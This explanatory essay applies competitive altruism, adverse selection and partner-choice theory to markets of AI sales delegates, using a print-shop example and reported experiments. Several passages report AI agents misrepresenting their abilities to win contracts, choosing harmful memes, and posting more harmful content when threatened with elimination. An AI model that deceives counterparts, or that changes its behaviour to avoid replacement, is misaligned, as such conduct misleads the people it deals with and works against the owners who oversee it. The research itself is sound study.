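# Competitive altruism and AI delegates: when competition to be chosen could reward trustworthiness

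## Competitive altruism and the problem it might solve

In competitive altruism, individuals try to be more generous than their rivals because others choose whom to deal with. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where Roberts (1998) proposed the idea in *Competitive altruism* as an addition to the older theory of reciprocity, in which animals return each other's favours. Psychologists then applied it to people. Hardy and Van Vugt used it in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* to explain large gifts to charity, care for strangers and unpaid extra work, which kinship and returned favours explain poorly.

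The idea is also relevant to markets in which AI agents negotiate, trade or work on behalf of people and firms. Competition between agents could make them more trustworthy if trustworthy agents win more business, but it could drive those agents out if nobody can tell them from exploitative ones.

### One order of theatre programmes

Suppose a theatre manager needs 2,000 programmes for an opening night on Friday and writes to a print shop whose owner has handed his sales to an AI agent. The agent quotes a price and a delivery date and closes the order, and the owner never reads the exchange. The owner is the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for, and the agent is his delegate. The manager is the counterpart, the party on the other side of the deal, which could also be an AI agent.

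The delegate can quote a date that the shop's schedule supports, or it can promise Friday regardless, take the order and deliver the manager's programmes on Monday. The manager can pay the invoice in full, or she can invent a fault and hold back half. Game theorists call the honest choice cooperating and the dishonest one defecting. With the payoffs below, the deal is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Manager cooperates | Manager defects |
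|---|---|---|
| **Delegate cooperates** | shop 3, theatre 3 | shop 0, theatre 5 |
| **Delegate defects** | shop 5, theatre 0 | shop 1, theatre 1 |

If the manager cooperates, the shop makes 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If she defects, it makes 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The shop does better by defecting in both cases, and so does the manager, so both defect and make 1 each when they could have made 3. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which Raihani and Bshary (2015) give in *Why humans might help strangers*: the temptation to defect (5) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the payoff for cooperating alone (0).

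Theory predicts that people will defect in a single anonymous encounter. Raihani and Bshary report that people often cooperate anyway in laboratory versions of such encounters. AI delegates can't be counted on to do the same, because an owner can set a delegate to maximise profit and it may never meet the same counterpart twice.

### How trustworthy delegates leave a market

The manager cannot tell in advance which kind of delegate she has. Assume that she pays honestly and that, on a new scale, she gains 10 from a trustworthy delegate and loses 10 to an exploitative one. When half of all delegates are trustworthy, she expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so she has no reason to prefer dealing over not dealing. When the trustworthy share falls to 40 percent, she expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so she stops dealing with all delegates, including the trustworthy ones that would have brought her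 10 each.

The prisoner's dilemma gives a reason for the share of cooperating delegates to fall. Against a counterpart who pays, a defecting delegate earns its owner 5 and a cooperating one earns 3. As long as counterparts cannot tell the two apart, both get the same number of orders, so an owner who compares earnings has a motive to switch from a cooperating delegate to a defecting one.

Haggling may not rescue the market. Suppose the manager asks for a discount large enough to bring her expected result back to zero, and that on a full-price order a trustworthy delegate earns a profit of 3 and an exploitative one earns 5. When 40 percent of delegates are trustworthy, she asks for 2 off. That leaves the trustworthy delegate with 1 and the exploitative one with 3, so more owners switch to exploitative delegates. When the trustworthy share falls to 30 percent, she needs 4 off. The trustworthy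 delegate would lose 1 on every order, so it leaves. Once only exploitative delegates remain, she would need 10 off from sellers that earn only 5, so no one trades. The withdrawal of trustworthy parties from a market in which others cannot tell them from exploitative ones is called unraveling.

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains the mechanism with used cars. An owner knows how good his car is, but a buyer knows only the average quality of the cars on sale. In the model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car could be sold at a price that leaves both sides better off. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth only three quarters of p to buyers. They will not pay p, whatever p is, so no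 cars are sold.

Akerlof used the car market to illustrate a broader argument about dishonesty, that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". He counted the cost of dishonesty as both what cheated buyers lose and the value of the honest business that never takes place. He also explained that good sellers do not fix the problem on their own because, when buyers judge by an average, the reward for selling something good goes mostly to the whole group of sellers. A print shop with a scrupulous delegate improves the reputation of AI sales agents everywhere but keeps very little of the benefit.

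Adverse selection can drive out good sellers without ending trade altogether. Autor (2004) gives an example with two kinds of used car in the lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*. Buyers value a good car at $2,000 and a bad one at $1,000, and owners of good cars want at least $1,600. If 40 percent of the cars are bad, the average car is worth $1,600 to a buyer and both kinds sell. If 50 percent are bad, the average falls to $1,500, so owners of good cars withdraw them and only bad cars trade, at $800 to $1,000. Such a market can function with many bad sellers and then lose all the good ones after a small further change, which makes their exit hard to foresee from the volume of trade.

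Evidence that real markets behave this way is harder to interpret than the models. Akerlof cited a 1956 American survey in which 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65. Insurers' fear of attracting the sickest applicants could explain the gap, but so could older people having less money to spend on premiums.

### When silence becomes a bad sign

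Things change if a delegate can prove its quality, for example by opening an audited record of its past deliveries. Suppose three delegates' orders are worth 9, 6 and 3 to a manager. Each delegate's owner knows his own figure, while the manager knows the three figures but not which delegate each belongs to. If all three stay silent, she assumes each is worth the average, 6. This undervalues the delegate worth 9, so its owner opens the record. The remaining two average 4.5, which gives the owner of the delegate worth 6 a reason to open its record too. Only the delegate worth 3 stays silent, and the manager can then infer its value.

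Economists also call this process unraveling, which is confusing because it runs in the opposite direction. Disclosure unraveling is a clearer name. Those with the highest quality reveal it first, and people come to take silence as a sign of low quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981.

Autor describes the two processes as rough inverses. In Akerlof's market, bad products pull down the price of good ones, whereas under disclosure good products pull down the price of bad ones. Which one occurs depends on whether sellers have a credible way to disclose and on what it costs. Autor illustrates the cost with paintings that buyers value at 50% more than their owners do, and an appraisal fee of $5,000. No owner who values a painting at less than $10,000 will pay for the appraisal, because the extra 50% would not cover the fee. If values are spread evenly from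 zero, unappraised paintings find no buyers, so the cheap end of the market closes even though any owner can buy an appraisal. Orders for theatre programmes are also cheap, by the standards of most markets, and an audit could easily cost more than the order earns.

Buyers must also draw the right conclusion from silence, and many do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender holds private information and a receiver acts on what the sender chooses to reveal. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts for the first step. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who kept quiet, and the process stalled. The senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, which suggests that those who hid bad news had correctly anticipated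 how receivers would respond.

In the example, if the manager still values a silent delegate at 6 after the best one has published its record, the delegate worth 6 gains nothing by publishing and the one worth 3 is valued at twice its worth. A theatre that orders programmes twice a year gets little feedback to correct the mistake. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure, which cites both Grossman and Milgrom, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

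### Competing to be chosen

Competitive altruism is a claim about raising the quality of delegates, whereas disclosure only reveals the quality they already have. Roberts argued that if individuals differ in generosity and can choose their partners, models of reciprocity can produce an escalation in altruistic behaviour, with each trying to outdo the others.

Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) describe the process in two stages in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, and trace the idea to the 1998 paper. In the first stage, which can be called assessment, individuals help others, or don't, where third parties can see or hear about it. In the second, partnership, they use what they have learned to pick partners. The helpful tend to end up with one another, and a beneficial partnership makes up for what they gave up to help earlier. The party that picks is the chooser, and the parties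 it may pick from are candidates. A candidate's rank matters most, so one whose help amounts to 4 loses the partnership to a rival at 5 and has a reason to go to 6.

Competitive altruism differs from indirect reciprocity, a better-known theory. Roberts and colleagues complain that researchers keep confusing the two. In indirect reciprocity, an observer gives something up to reward someone who helped a third party. In competitive altruism, the chooser makes no such sacrifice, because she picks the partner who will be best for her. This is useful in a market, because the theatre manager can choose an honest print shop just to get her programmes on Friday, without caring about rewarding honesty.

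Roberts and colleagues prefer the names "reputation-based partner choice" for the whole process and "competitive helping" for the escalation, since some biologists reserve "altruism" for acts that leave the actor worse off over a lifetime. The same caution applies to AI delegates, because the argument doesn't require them to have kind motives. In the print shop's case, the delegate's modest act of generosity is passing up the extra 2 it could have made by lying about the date.

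Roberts and colleagues say the process requires that candidates differ in their ability or intentions, that their helpful acts give others information, and that choosers be free to choose. Hardy and Van Vugt add that the behaviour must involve some sacrifice, reliably indicate an underlying trait and bring a long-term benefit. Researchers can use formal models to work out when it is worthwhile. Experiments on people have found the escalation in some settings, but *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports a game in which adding partner choice to observation did not significantly increase what people invested.

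Of these conditions, AI delegates fit the need for a reliable sign worst. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their two-stage scheme assumes past help predicts future help. They find this reasonable where helping reflects a stable physical ability or a stable stake in the other party, or where individuals would lose by changing their behaviour. A delegate may lack all three. The owner of the print shop could rewrite the delegate's instructions between orders with little effort, and keep the reputation it had earned under the old ones.

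### Leaving a partner and disciplining one

Partner choice is the freedom to select, refuse or leave a partner. Partner control means changing a fixed partner's behaviour by rewarding or punishing it. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) recounts the history of this distinction in biology. From the 1980s, biologists mostly modelled cooperation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between fixed partners. Cooperation can survive in such a model because each side can respond to defection by defecting. The models left out the possibility that a dissatisfied animal might go elsewhere.

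In the early 1990s Noë and Hammerstein were among those who proposed treating cooperation in nature as a market, in which traders compete to offer the better deal. Cleaner wrasses, for example, are small fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish and sometimes bite the clients too. Clients that can swim to another cleaning station get better service than local clients that cannot. A field experiment found a similar effect in vervet monkeys. When a low-ranking female was the only one able to provide food to her group, the others groomed her generously. After the experimenters set up a second provider, she received significantly less grooming.

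Hammerstein and Noë judge that in half a century researchers have found few convincing examples of cooperation based on repeated games alone, while support for partner choice has grown steadily. They are assessing their own theory, partner choice, but they concede that some more promising examples of cooperation through repeated games have appeared. They also do not treat the two mechanisms as alternatives, because leaving a partner hurts it much as punishment would.

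To exercise control, the theatre manager must place repeat orders with the same shop or have a contract she is willing to enforce, and few people would go to court over late programmes. She can exercise choice if there is a second print shop she could use instead.

It also requires her to know something about the two shops. Male fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) transfer a toxic protein during mating that shortens the female's life. Hammerstein and Noë observe that choosy females could, in principle, force males to become less toxic. The females would need a way to test for the toxin before mating. The manager is in much the same position if she can choose from ten shops but knows nothing about any of them. She can refuse and switch as often as she likes, but her choices will put no pressure on the shops to be honest.

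### Two sets of choosers

In Roberts's theory, the animal that acts generously bears the loss and gains the partnership. When a delegate acts, its principal bears the loss and takes the profit, and also decides which delegate to use. Counterparts therefore select among delegates by accepting or refusing deals, while principals select among them by using one and dropping another.

The owner and the manager may want opposite things from a delegate. When the manager cooperates, she gets 3 if the delegate cooperates and 0 if it defects, while the owner gets 3 and 5. The owner also chooses first, so the manager can pick only among delegates that owners have already decided to use, and her refusals affect the next generation of delegates only by changing what owners earn. Suppose a fifth of counterparts recognise an exploitative delegate and turn it away. It then averages 4 for each counterpart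 it approaches, so the owner still prefers it to a trustworthy delegate that everybody accepts and that averages 3. If half of them turn it away, it averages 2.5, and he prefers the trustworthy one.

Economists have long studied a related difficulty, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer hands over a job and then has limited power over how the employee does it. Hammerstein and Noë find a version of it in the lazuli bunting, a North American songbird. Established males let only the dullest-looking yearling males settle beside their territories, as these are the least likely to attract the established males' own mates. This favours yearlings that delay their adult colours, a trait that suits the established males whether or not females would have preferred it. Similarly, principals who select delegates for their profit margins can expect delegates that are good at producing them.

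The two sides' interests do not always clash. An owner who lives on repeat business wants delivery dates that his shop can keep, and he will dislike a delegate that loses him customers. The counterpart's preference is also an unreliable guide to trustworthiness, because a delegate can be generous with its principal's money. The theatre manager might well favour the delegate that cuts the price by 40 percent. The owner would rightly regard that discount as a fault, and it would not help her judge whether the programmes will arrive by Friday.

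## Finding out which way a market selects its delegates

Others besides the print shop's owner and the theatre manager may help decide which delegates a market keeps. Suppose the shop rents its delegate from a software company and finds customers through an online marketplace. The company can copy its highest-earning delegate's instructions into all its other delegates, and the marketplace can rank delegates or expel them. Before changing such a market, a designer should write down who makes these decisions and where each decision-maker's money comes from.

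| Who decides | What they can do with a delegate | What they gain from |
|---|---|---|
| Print shop owner | Use it, rewrite its instructions, drop it | Profit on each order |
| Theatre manager | Accept or refuse its offer | Programmes that arrive by Friday |
| Software company | Copy it, update it, withdraw it | Fees from shop owners |
| Marketplace | Rank it, fine it, expel it | Commission on each order |

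Only the manager loses directly when the programmes come late. If she has paid, the owner keeps his profit, the software company its fee and the marketplace its commission. The marketplace would eventually lose money if enough managers left, but having to refund its commission on every late order would give it a reason to act much sooner.

The designer should also check that selection is happening at all. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, take three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, heredity and differential propagation. For delegates, this means they behave differently from one another, new ones inherit instructions from old ones, and some get copied more than others. If every print shop in town rents the same delegate with the same instructions, the manager's refusals cannot favour an honest one,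 because all the delegates behave alike.

It is also harder to tell which way a market selects its delegates when one company controls many of them. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat the AI agents as independent, although those owned by the same company may act in a coordinated way. A company's software update could change every delegate it rents out overnight, whether or not any counterpart had rewarded the change.

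Where selection occurs, its direction depends on which delegates earn more for the people who copy them. The designer can estimate this by comparing what trustworthy and exploitative delegates earn under the current rules.

### What owners put into their delegates

Owners choose before any counterpart does, and there is some reason to expect them to choose badly. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier evidence that people can shift the blame for selfish decisions by delegating to other people. Several studies suggest that delegating to machines also encourages selfishness and cheating, and one found that people escape punishment more easily when they delegate to a machine than to a person. The print shop's owner might hesitate to promise an order for Friday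 himself when he knows that his press is busy, but he may feel less responsible if he tells a delegate to win as many orders as possible and never reads what it promises.

Other experiments found fairer behaviour when people delegated. One explanation is that an artificial delegate works as a commitment device. Its principal has to choose a strategy before seeing anyone else behave selfishly, and cannot change it out of anger during the game.

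Terrucha and colleagues tested this with 460 people in groups of four. Each person received 40 coins, and over ten rounds the group had to pay 80 coins into a shared account. If it fell short, its members had a 50 percent chance of losing whatever they had left. A person who gave a fair share of 20 in a successful group kept 20 for certain. If nobody gave anything, each had an even chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average. Some participants chose their own contribution in every round. Others programmed an agent that responded to what the rest of the group gave in the previous round and could switch strategies once the account reached a set amount.

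When contributions could only be 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, the groups that delegated gave significantly more than those that didn't. Their accounts averaged 91.78 coins, well over the target. The experimenters then announced an unexpected second game, for which people could reprogram their agents, and the average fell to 79.85. Yet the delegating groups reached the target no more often than the others in either game. Many groups can fail even when the average is just under 80.

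With five possible amounts instead of three, groups that delegated gave about as much as groups that played for themselves but succeeded much less often. In both games, 91 percent of the groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with around half of those that delegated. Terrucha and colleagues attribute the failures to imprecise programming, which nobody could correct during the game. A print shop's owner could likewise give his delegate honest instructions and still disappoint the theatre if those instructions don't cover a broken press.

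Delegators whose group had missed the target raised their contributions in the second game by much more than delegators whose group had reached it. Among groups that played for themselves, those that had failed gave less in the second game than those that had succeeded. Only seven of the self-playing groups had failed, though, which is a small sample.

These results are weak evidence of how an owner will instruct a sales delegate, because the players shared the loss when their group failed. The print shop's owner does not share the theatre's loss when the programmes are late, at least on a single order. Players in the experiment also could not choose a partner or replace a delegate with a more profitable one. Han and colleagues still list as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less inclined to cooperate and be honest. A designer therefore has to look at the instructions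 owners actually write, and at who bears the loss when those instructions go wrong.

### Selection on traits that nobody pays for

An owner can also select for dishonesty without meaning to. If he keeps whichever delegate makes money and drops the others, he may never look at how any of them behave.

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated this sort of selection with populations of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. Agents went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. The simulation replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a copy of one from the five most profitable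 survivors, rewritten by a language model that was not told which way to change it.

In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer and nothing for length. In the other, they paid no fines but were charged one unit for every token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one) they produced. Each market ran ten times for 25 rounds. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market with fines. In the market with token charges, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, and average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens per question.

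At the start, the average agent could expect to lose about the same amount in both markets. With 63 percent of answers wrong, its expected return in the market with fines was 100 − 0.63 × 500 = −215 a round. In the market with token charges, it was 100 − 309 = −209. The populations moved in opposite directions because agents lost money for wrong answers in the first market and for using tokens in the second. They could break even by getting 80 percent of answers right in the first, and by using no more than 100 tokens in the second.

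No agent planned this. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The change is visible in the surviving prompts. One from the market with fines includes the instruction "Double-check your calculations", while one from the market with token charges begins "You are a silent calculator".

Accuracy collapsed in the market with token charges, although agents were neither rewarded nor penalised for accuracy itself. It collapsed because agents that write out their working use more tokens and also get more answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other.

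The same thing could happen to honesty. The print shop's delegate has to check the press schedule to quote a realistic delivery date, which takes time and tokens. An owner who favours cheap, quick negotiations could end up with delegates that skip this step and promise everyone Friday, even though he never wanted them to lie. A designer can test for this by seeing whether the delegates that cost least to run are also the ones whose orders arrive late.

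Copying can change delegates even when nobody selects among them. In a third version of the experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it may mean that the rewriting model tends to produce more careful prompts. The effect of the fines is therefore better measured by the difference between 94 and 67 percent, which is significant, than by the whole rise from 37 to 94 percent. Token use also rose in the market with fines, from 312 to 443, but this rise was not statistically distinguishable from the change under random replacement. A designer of a real market could make a similar comparison by copying some delegates at random instead of by profit.

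The effect of selection may also depend on the underlying model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a donation game over ten generations. The better-scoring half of each generation survived and passed on advice. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The experiment had no version that replaced agents at random, so some of these changes may have come from the way new strategies were written rather than from selection.

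In the arithmetic market, unlike in most real markets, buyers could not refuse a wrong answer and the agents never dealt with one another. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where somebody verifies the work, but they note that in many fields the work cannot be verified or nobody verifies it. Even buyers who can refuse are not fully protected. In another experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues cite, agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

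### How selection can reverse direction

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do deal with one another. They used six AI models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each one to maximise its own points, much as an owner might tell a delegate to maximise profit.

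Each model made more than 8,000 decisions across four games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, three players decided whether to contribute to a common pot. In the third, a trust game, one player invested money with another who could keep the returns. In the fourth, two sellers could gain by undercutting each other. To combine the results, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates.

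With nothing added to the games, the models averaged 0.072. Nearly all of them defected nearly all the time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated at all often. The experimenters then added rules to the games, which they call cooperation mechanisms:

- Under repetition, the same players met round after round and could respond to each other's past moves.
- Under reputation, players met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's recent games. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn.
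- Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a third party with a published plan, for example to cooperate only if everyone else had handed over their decisions too.
- Under contracts, players could agree on payments to each other that depended on what they did.

In the theatre example, suppose the shop and the theatre agree to a contract under which whoever defects pays the other 3. If the manager cooperates, the delegate now gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting. If she defects, it gets 0 + 3 = 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out. The delegate therefore does better by cooperating whatever the manager does, and the same is true for her.

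Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users moved to the models that scored best. They started with equal shares of all six and ran a thousand steps of replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which types with higher payoffs become more common. At each step, they multiplied each model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff), then rescaled the shares to sum to one.

In the print shop example, a small advantage can build up quickly. Suppose that half of all delegates are exploitative and earn 5, while the trustworthy half earn 3. The ratio of exploitative to trustworthy delegates grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, at each step, so after ten steps 88 percent are exploitative. If half of all counterparts turn exploitative delegates away, those delegates earn only 2.5 on average, and the trustworthy share grows instead. It grows more slowly because the gap in earnings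 is smaller, reaching 62 percent after ten steps.

| Rule added to the games | Average payoff with equal shares | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | Not reported |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | Not reported |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With no mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was, because GPT-4o earned least and lost its share. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection brought the average almost to the level of full cooperation. GPT-4o did badly here too, this time because it often failed to use the mechanism, for instance by not handing its decision to a mediator when that was clearly in its interest. As such models became rarer, the others cooperated with fewer interruptions.

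The six models did not change during this process. Cooperation rose because the models that cooperated well under the new rules took a larger share of the games, which can be called sorting. The simulation could not produce the escalation that competitive altruism also involves, and it did not introduce new delegates designed to exploit the mechanisms. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an article about the project, Tewolde lists robustness against stronger and more exploitative agents among the questions still under study.

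The starting population may also matter. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be stable under each of the mechanisms if further rounds are likely enough and, for reputation, the record is detailed enough. But universal defection is stable too. A market that starts with mostly exploitative delegates might therefore stay that way, even under rules that worked well when all six models were equally common.

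Current earnings can also be a poor guide to which delegates will last. In the common-pot game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest score when all six models were equally common. By the end of the simulation it had the second-lowest, because the population it faced had changed. A designer who compares delegates' earnings should repeat the comparison for the mix of delegates that selection is likely to produce.

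The missing figures for reputation are unfortunate, because reputation is the closest of these mechanisms to competitive altruism. To simulate selection, the experimenters needed a table of how each model fares against every other. They judged that they could not sensibly construct one from the reputation games, in which partners keep changing. So *CoopEval* leaves open whether selection would favour cooperative agents under reputation alone.

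Even in the reputation games, players could not choose their partners. The experimenters paired them at random every round, and a player who disliked a partner's record could defect but not leave. In the repeated games, each player kept the same partner throughout. A good record could therefore earn an agent better treatment from its partners, but not more games.

Cooperating in one round did not reliably win cooperation in the next. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. Since nobody had a record in the first round, a general decline in cooperation over time might account for some of this. The models mentioned uncertainty about other players in their written reasoning far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism. Tewolde suggests that agents find a contract easier to use because the new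 incentives are explicit in it, whereas they have to work out for themselves what a partner's history implies. He cautions that the ranking applies to these versions of the mechanisms, and that reputation might do better if agents could agree on how to judge a record.

### A platform where harmful delegates earn less

Competition for earnings does not always favour the worst behaviour. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete on a simulated social media platform by posting memes about real events. In each round, an agent chose a meme and a community to post it in, and earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, such as those that contained slurs, mocked a disability or presented a fabricated claim as fact.

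Ten models competed in a tournament. The three that chose harmful memes least often, in 22 to 23 percent of rounds, took the top three places with about 69,000 to 74,000 karma. The two that chose them most often, in 88 and 92 percent of rounds, took the last two places with about 40,000 and 32,000. The pattern was weaker in the middle, where Mistral Large finished fourth although half of its choices were harmful.

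The platform's removal rule explains most of this result. A post in the right community earned six times its base value, b, and harmful memes tended to have slightly higher base values than good jokes. But the platform removed 30 percent of harmful posts, and for each removed post the agent earned nothing and lost 4b. A harmful post was therefore worth 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b on average, half as much as a harmless post with the same base value.

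A more lenient rule would have changed the result. The median base value was 874 for harmful memes and 738 for the best category of jokes. If the platform removes a share r of harmful posts, the two are worth the same when 874 × (6 − 10r) = 738 × 6, so r is about 9 percent. Sakib and colleagues report the same threshold from their event-by-event calculation. But in 39 of the 98 events, the best harmful meme would have earned less than the best joke even if the platform had removed nothing, so moderation was not the only reason harmful memes did poorly.

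The agents did not respond to the rule. When the experimenters raised the removal rate to 50 percent and told the agents so, harmful choices did not fall. In the tournament, agents chose harmful memes in 63 percent of rounds that followed a removal and in 35 percent of rounds that followed a clean round. This gives no sign that they learned from being punished. It also does not prove that punishment made them worse, because the agents that post the most harmful memes also have the most removals. The rule could improve such a market only if somebody looked at the standings and replaced the losing agents, which nobody in the tournament did.

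Telling agents that they might be replaced had the opposite effect. In a separate test with three models, Sakib and colleagues gave agents a karma target, then added a rule that those who missed it would be eliminated. Even when calmly worded, the rule raised harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent, although such choices earned less on average. Asking the agents to pursue karma aggressively, without the threat of elimination, did not cause this rise. An owner who tells his delegate that it must win fifty orders this month or be switched off may therefore get more false promises from it, even in a marketplace where false promises lose money.

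## Calculating when being chosen is worth the generosity

An owner who compares earnings will keep an honest delegate if honesty earns more through extra business than it costs. On a single order, honesty costs the print shop the extra 2 that a false promise would have earned. Whether the owner gets that 2 back depends on how much he gains when a customer picks his shop over a rival, and on how much his delegate's conduct affects her choice. Raihani and Bshary suggest that helping a stranger can similarly benefit the helper, by turning the stranger into a regular partner.

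Suppose the theatre manager gives two print shops a small trial order each, then gives one of them the printing for the whole season. The prize of being chosen, V, is 20, which is how much better off the chosen shop's owner is than if she had passed him over. With probability p, the manager finds out how both delegates behaved during the trial. Otherwise she picks at random. These figures are made up, and the calculations based on them are only illustrations.

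### When honesty pays for itself

Each of the two delegates either gives the manager a realistic delivery date or doesn't. If she finds out that only one was honest, she picks that one. If both behaved alike, she picks at random.

Against a dishonest rival, an honest delegate wins with probability p + (1 − p)/2, where p is the chance that the manager learns the truth. A dishonest delegate would win half the time, so honesty adds p/2 to the chance of winning. It adds the same amount against an honest rival. With a prize of 20, honesty raises the delegate's expected winnings by 20 × p/2 = 10p. Being honest means giving up 2, so it is worthwhile when p is above 0.2.

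Honesty is harder to sustain with ten shops. When the manager knows who was honest, she picks one of the honest shops at random, so they share the part of the prize that depends on their conduct, which is pV. At p = 0.5 that part is worth 10, which covers a cost of 2 for each of five honest shops. If all ten were honest, each would gain 1 from its honesty and pay 2 for it, so some would do better by lying. The prize would have to be 40 to support ten honest shops at the same visibility.

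### When delegates can outbid each other

Once a delegate has given an honest delivery date, it can't be any more honest about it, but it can always be more generous. It can offer to check the proofs for free, reprint a smudged batch or throw in posters. Let g be the amount a candidate spends on the manager during the trial. The manager keeps the gift even if she picks the other shop. Assume for now that when she can see both gifts, she always picks the shop that gave the larger one.

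If p = 1, each delegate can win by giving slightly more than its rival, so the gifts rise towards the prize of 20. Near 20, the winner gains almost nothing and the loser loses almost 20, so the loser would do better to give nothing. But its rival could then win with a gift of 1, and the gifts would start rising again, so no fixed gift is stable.

In the stable solution, each delegate chooses its gift at random between 0 and pV, with every amount equally likely. A delegate that gives g then gives more than its rival with probability g/(pV). This adds pV × g/(pV) = g to its expected winnings, which equals the amount it gave. No gift in the range does better than any other, so neither delegate has a reason to change. The average gift is pV/2.

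Real choosers make mistakes when they compare offers. Suppose the manager's chance of picking each shop is proportional to its gift, so that a delegate giving 6 against a rival's 4 wins 60 percent of the time. A slightly larger gift now brings only a slightly better chance, and both delegates settle on a fixed gift of pV/4, which is 5 when p = 1. A delegate that raised its gift to 6 would increase its chance of winning from 50 to 54.5 percent, gaining 0.91 on average but giving away 1 more. If it lowered its gift to 4, its chance would fall to 44.4 percent, and it would lose 1.11 on average while giving away 1 less.

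| How the manager compares gifts she can see | Visibility (p) | Average gift from each delegate | What each shop keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger gift always wins | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| The larger gift always wins | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chances are proportional to gifts | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Chances are proportional to gifts | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| She sees nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The two shops would do best if neither gave anything, since each would then win half the time and keep 10 on average. Competition moves some or all of this from the owners to the manager.

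Each delegate gives less when there are more candidates. If the chance of being chosen is proportional to the gift, each of n delegates gives pV(n − 1)/n². With p = 1 and V = 20, each gives 5 when there are two delegates, 3.2 when there are five and 1.8 when there are ten. The total rises from 10 to 16 to 18, and approaches 20 as more delegates join. So if a designer recruits more print shops, the manager could receive more in total even though each shop gives less.

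The delegates could also compete with promises instead of gifts. Suppose each signs a binding contract to give the manager a certain amount if she picks it, and she can read both contracts. The losing delegate gives nothing, so each has reason to outbid the other, with 16 beating 15 and so on, until the promise reaches V, which is 20 here. The manager receives the same amount on average when two delegates give in advance and the larger gift always wins, but with contracts the chosen delegate gives all of it. If she reads the contracts only half the time, the delegates go back to varying their offers, and the chosen one gives 10 on average.

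This case does little to explain animal behaviour. Hammerstein and Noë point out that no other species has laws and courts that could enforce almost any bargain. They add that economists now recognise that people do not always keep their contracts either.

### Where choosiness comes from

The worked example assumes that the manager bothers to choose. In 2008, the biologist John McNamara and colleagues published a model of how individuals could become choosy. The University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy* describes the model.

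In the model, an infinite population plays in rounds. As Bownds (2008) explains in *Coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, each individual inherits two traits: how much effort it makes for its partner and the least effort it will accept from one. Neither trait changes in response to what the partner does. In each round, individuals play in pairs, and each does best if its partner does most of the work. After the round, partners can stay together or "divorce", as Yam's *Choosiness for Cooperation* calls it, and each get a new partner at random.

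An individual that leaves its partner has to search for a new one, so leaving may not be worthwhile at first. It is worthwhile only if better partners are available and the individual will live long enough to benefit from one. When both are true, selection favours individuals that demand more from their partners. Uncooperative individuals then get left repeatedly and have to search again each time, so selection begins to favour greater effort too. Choosiness and cooperation rise together, even in a population that started out uncooperative.

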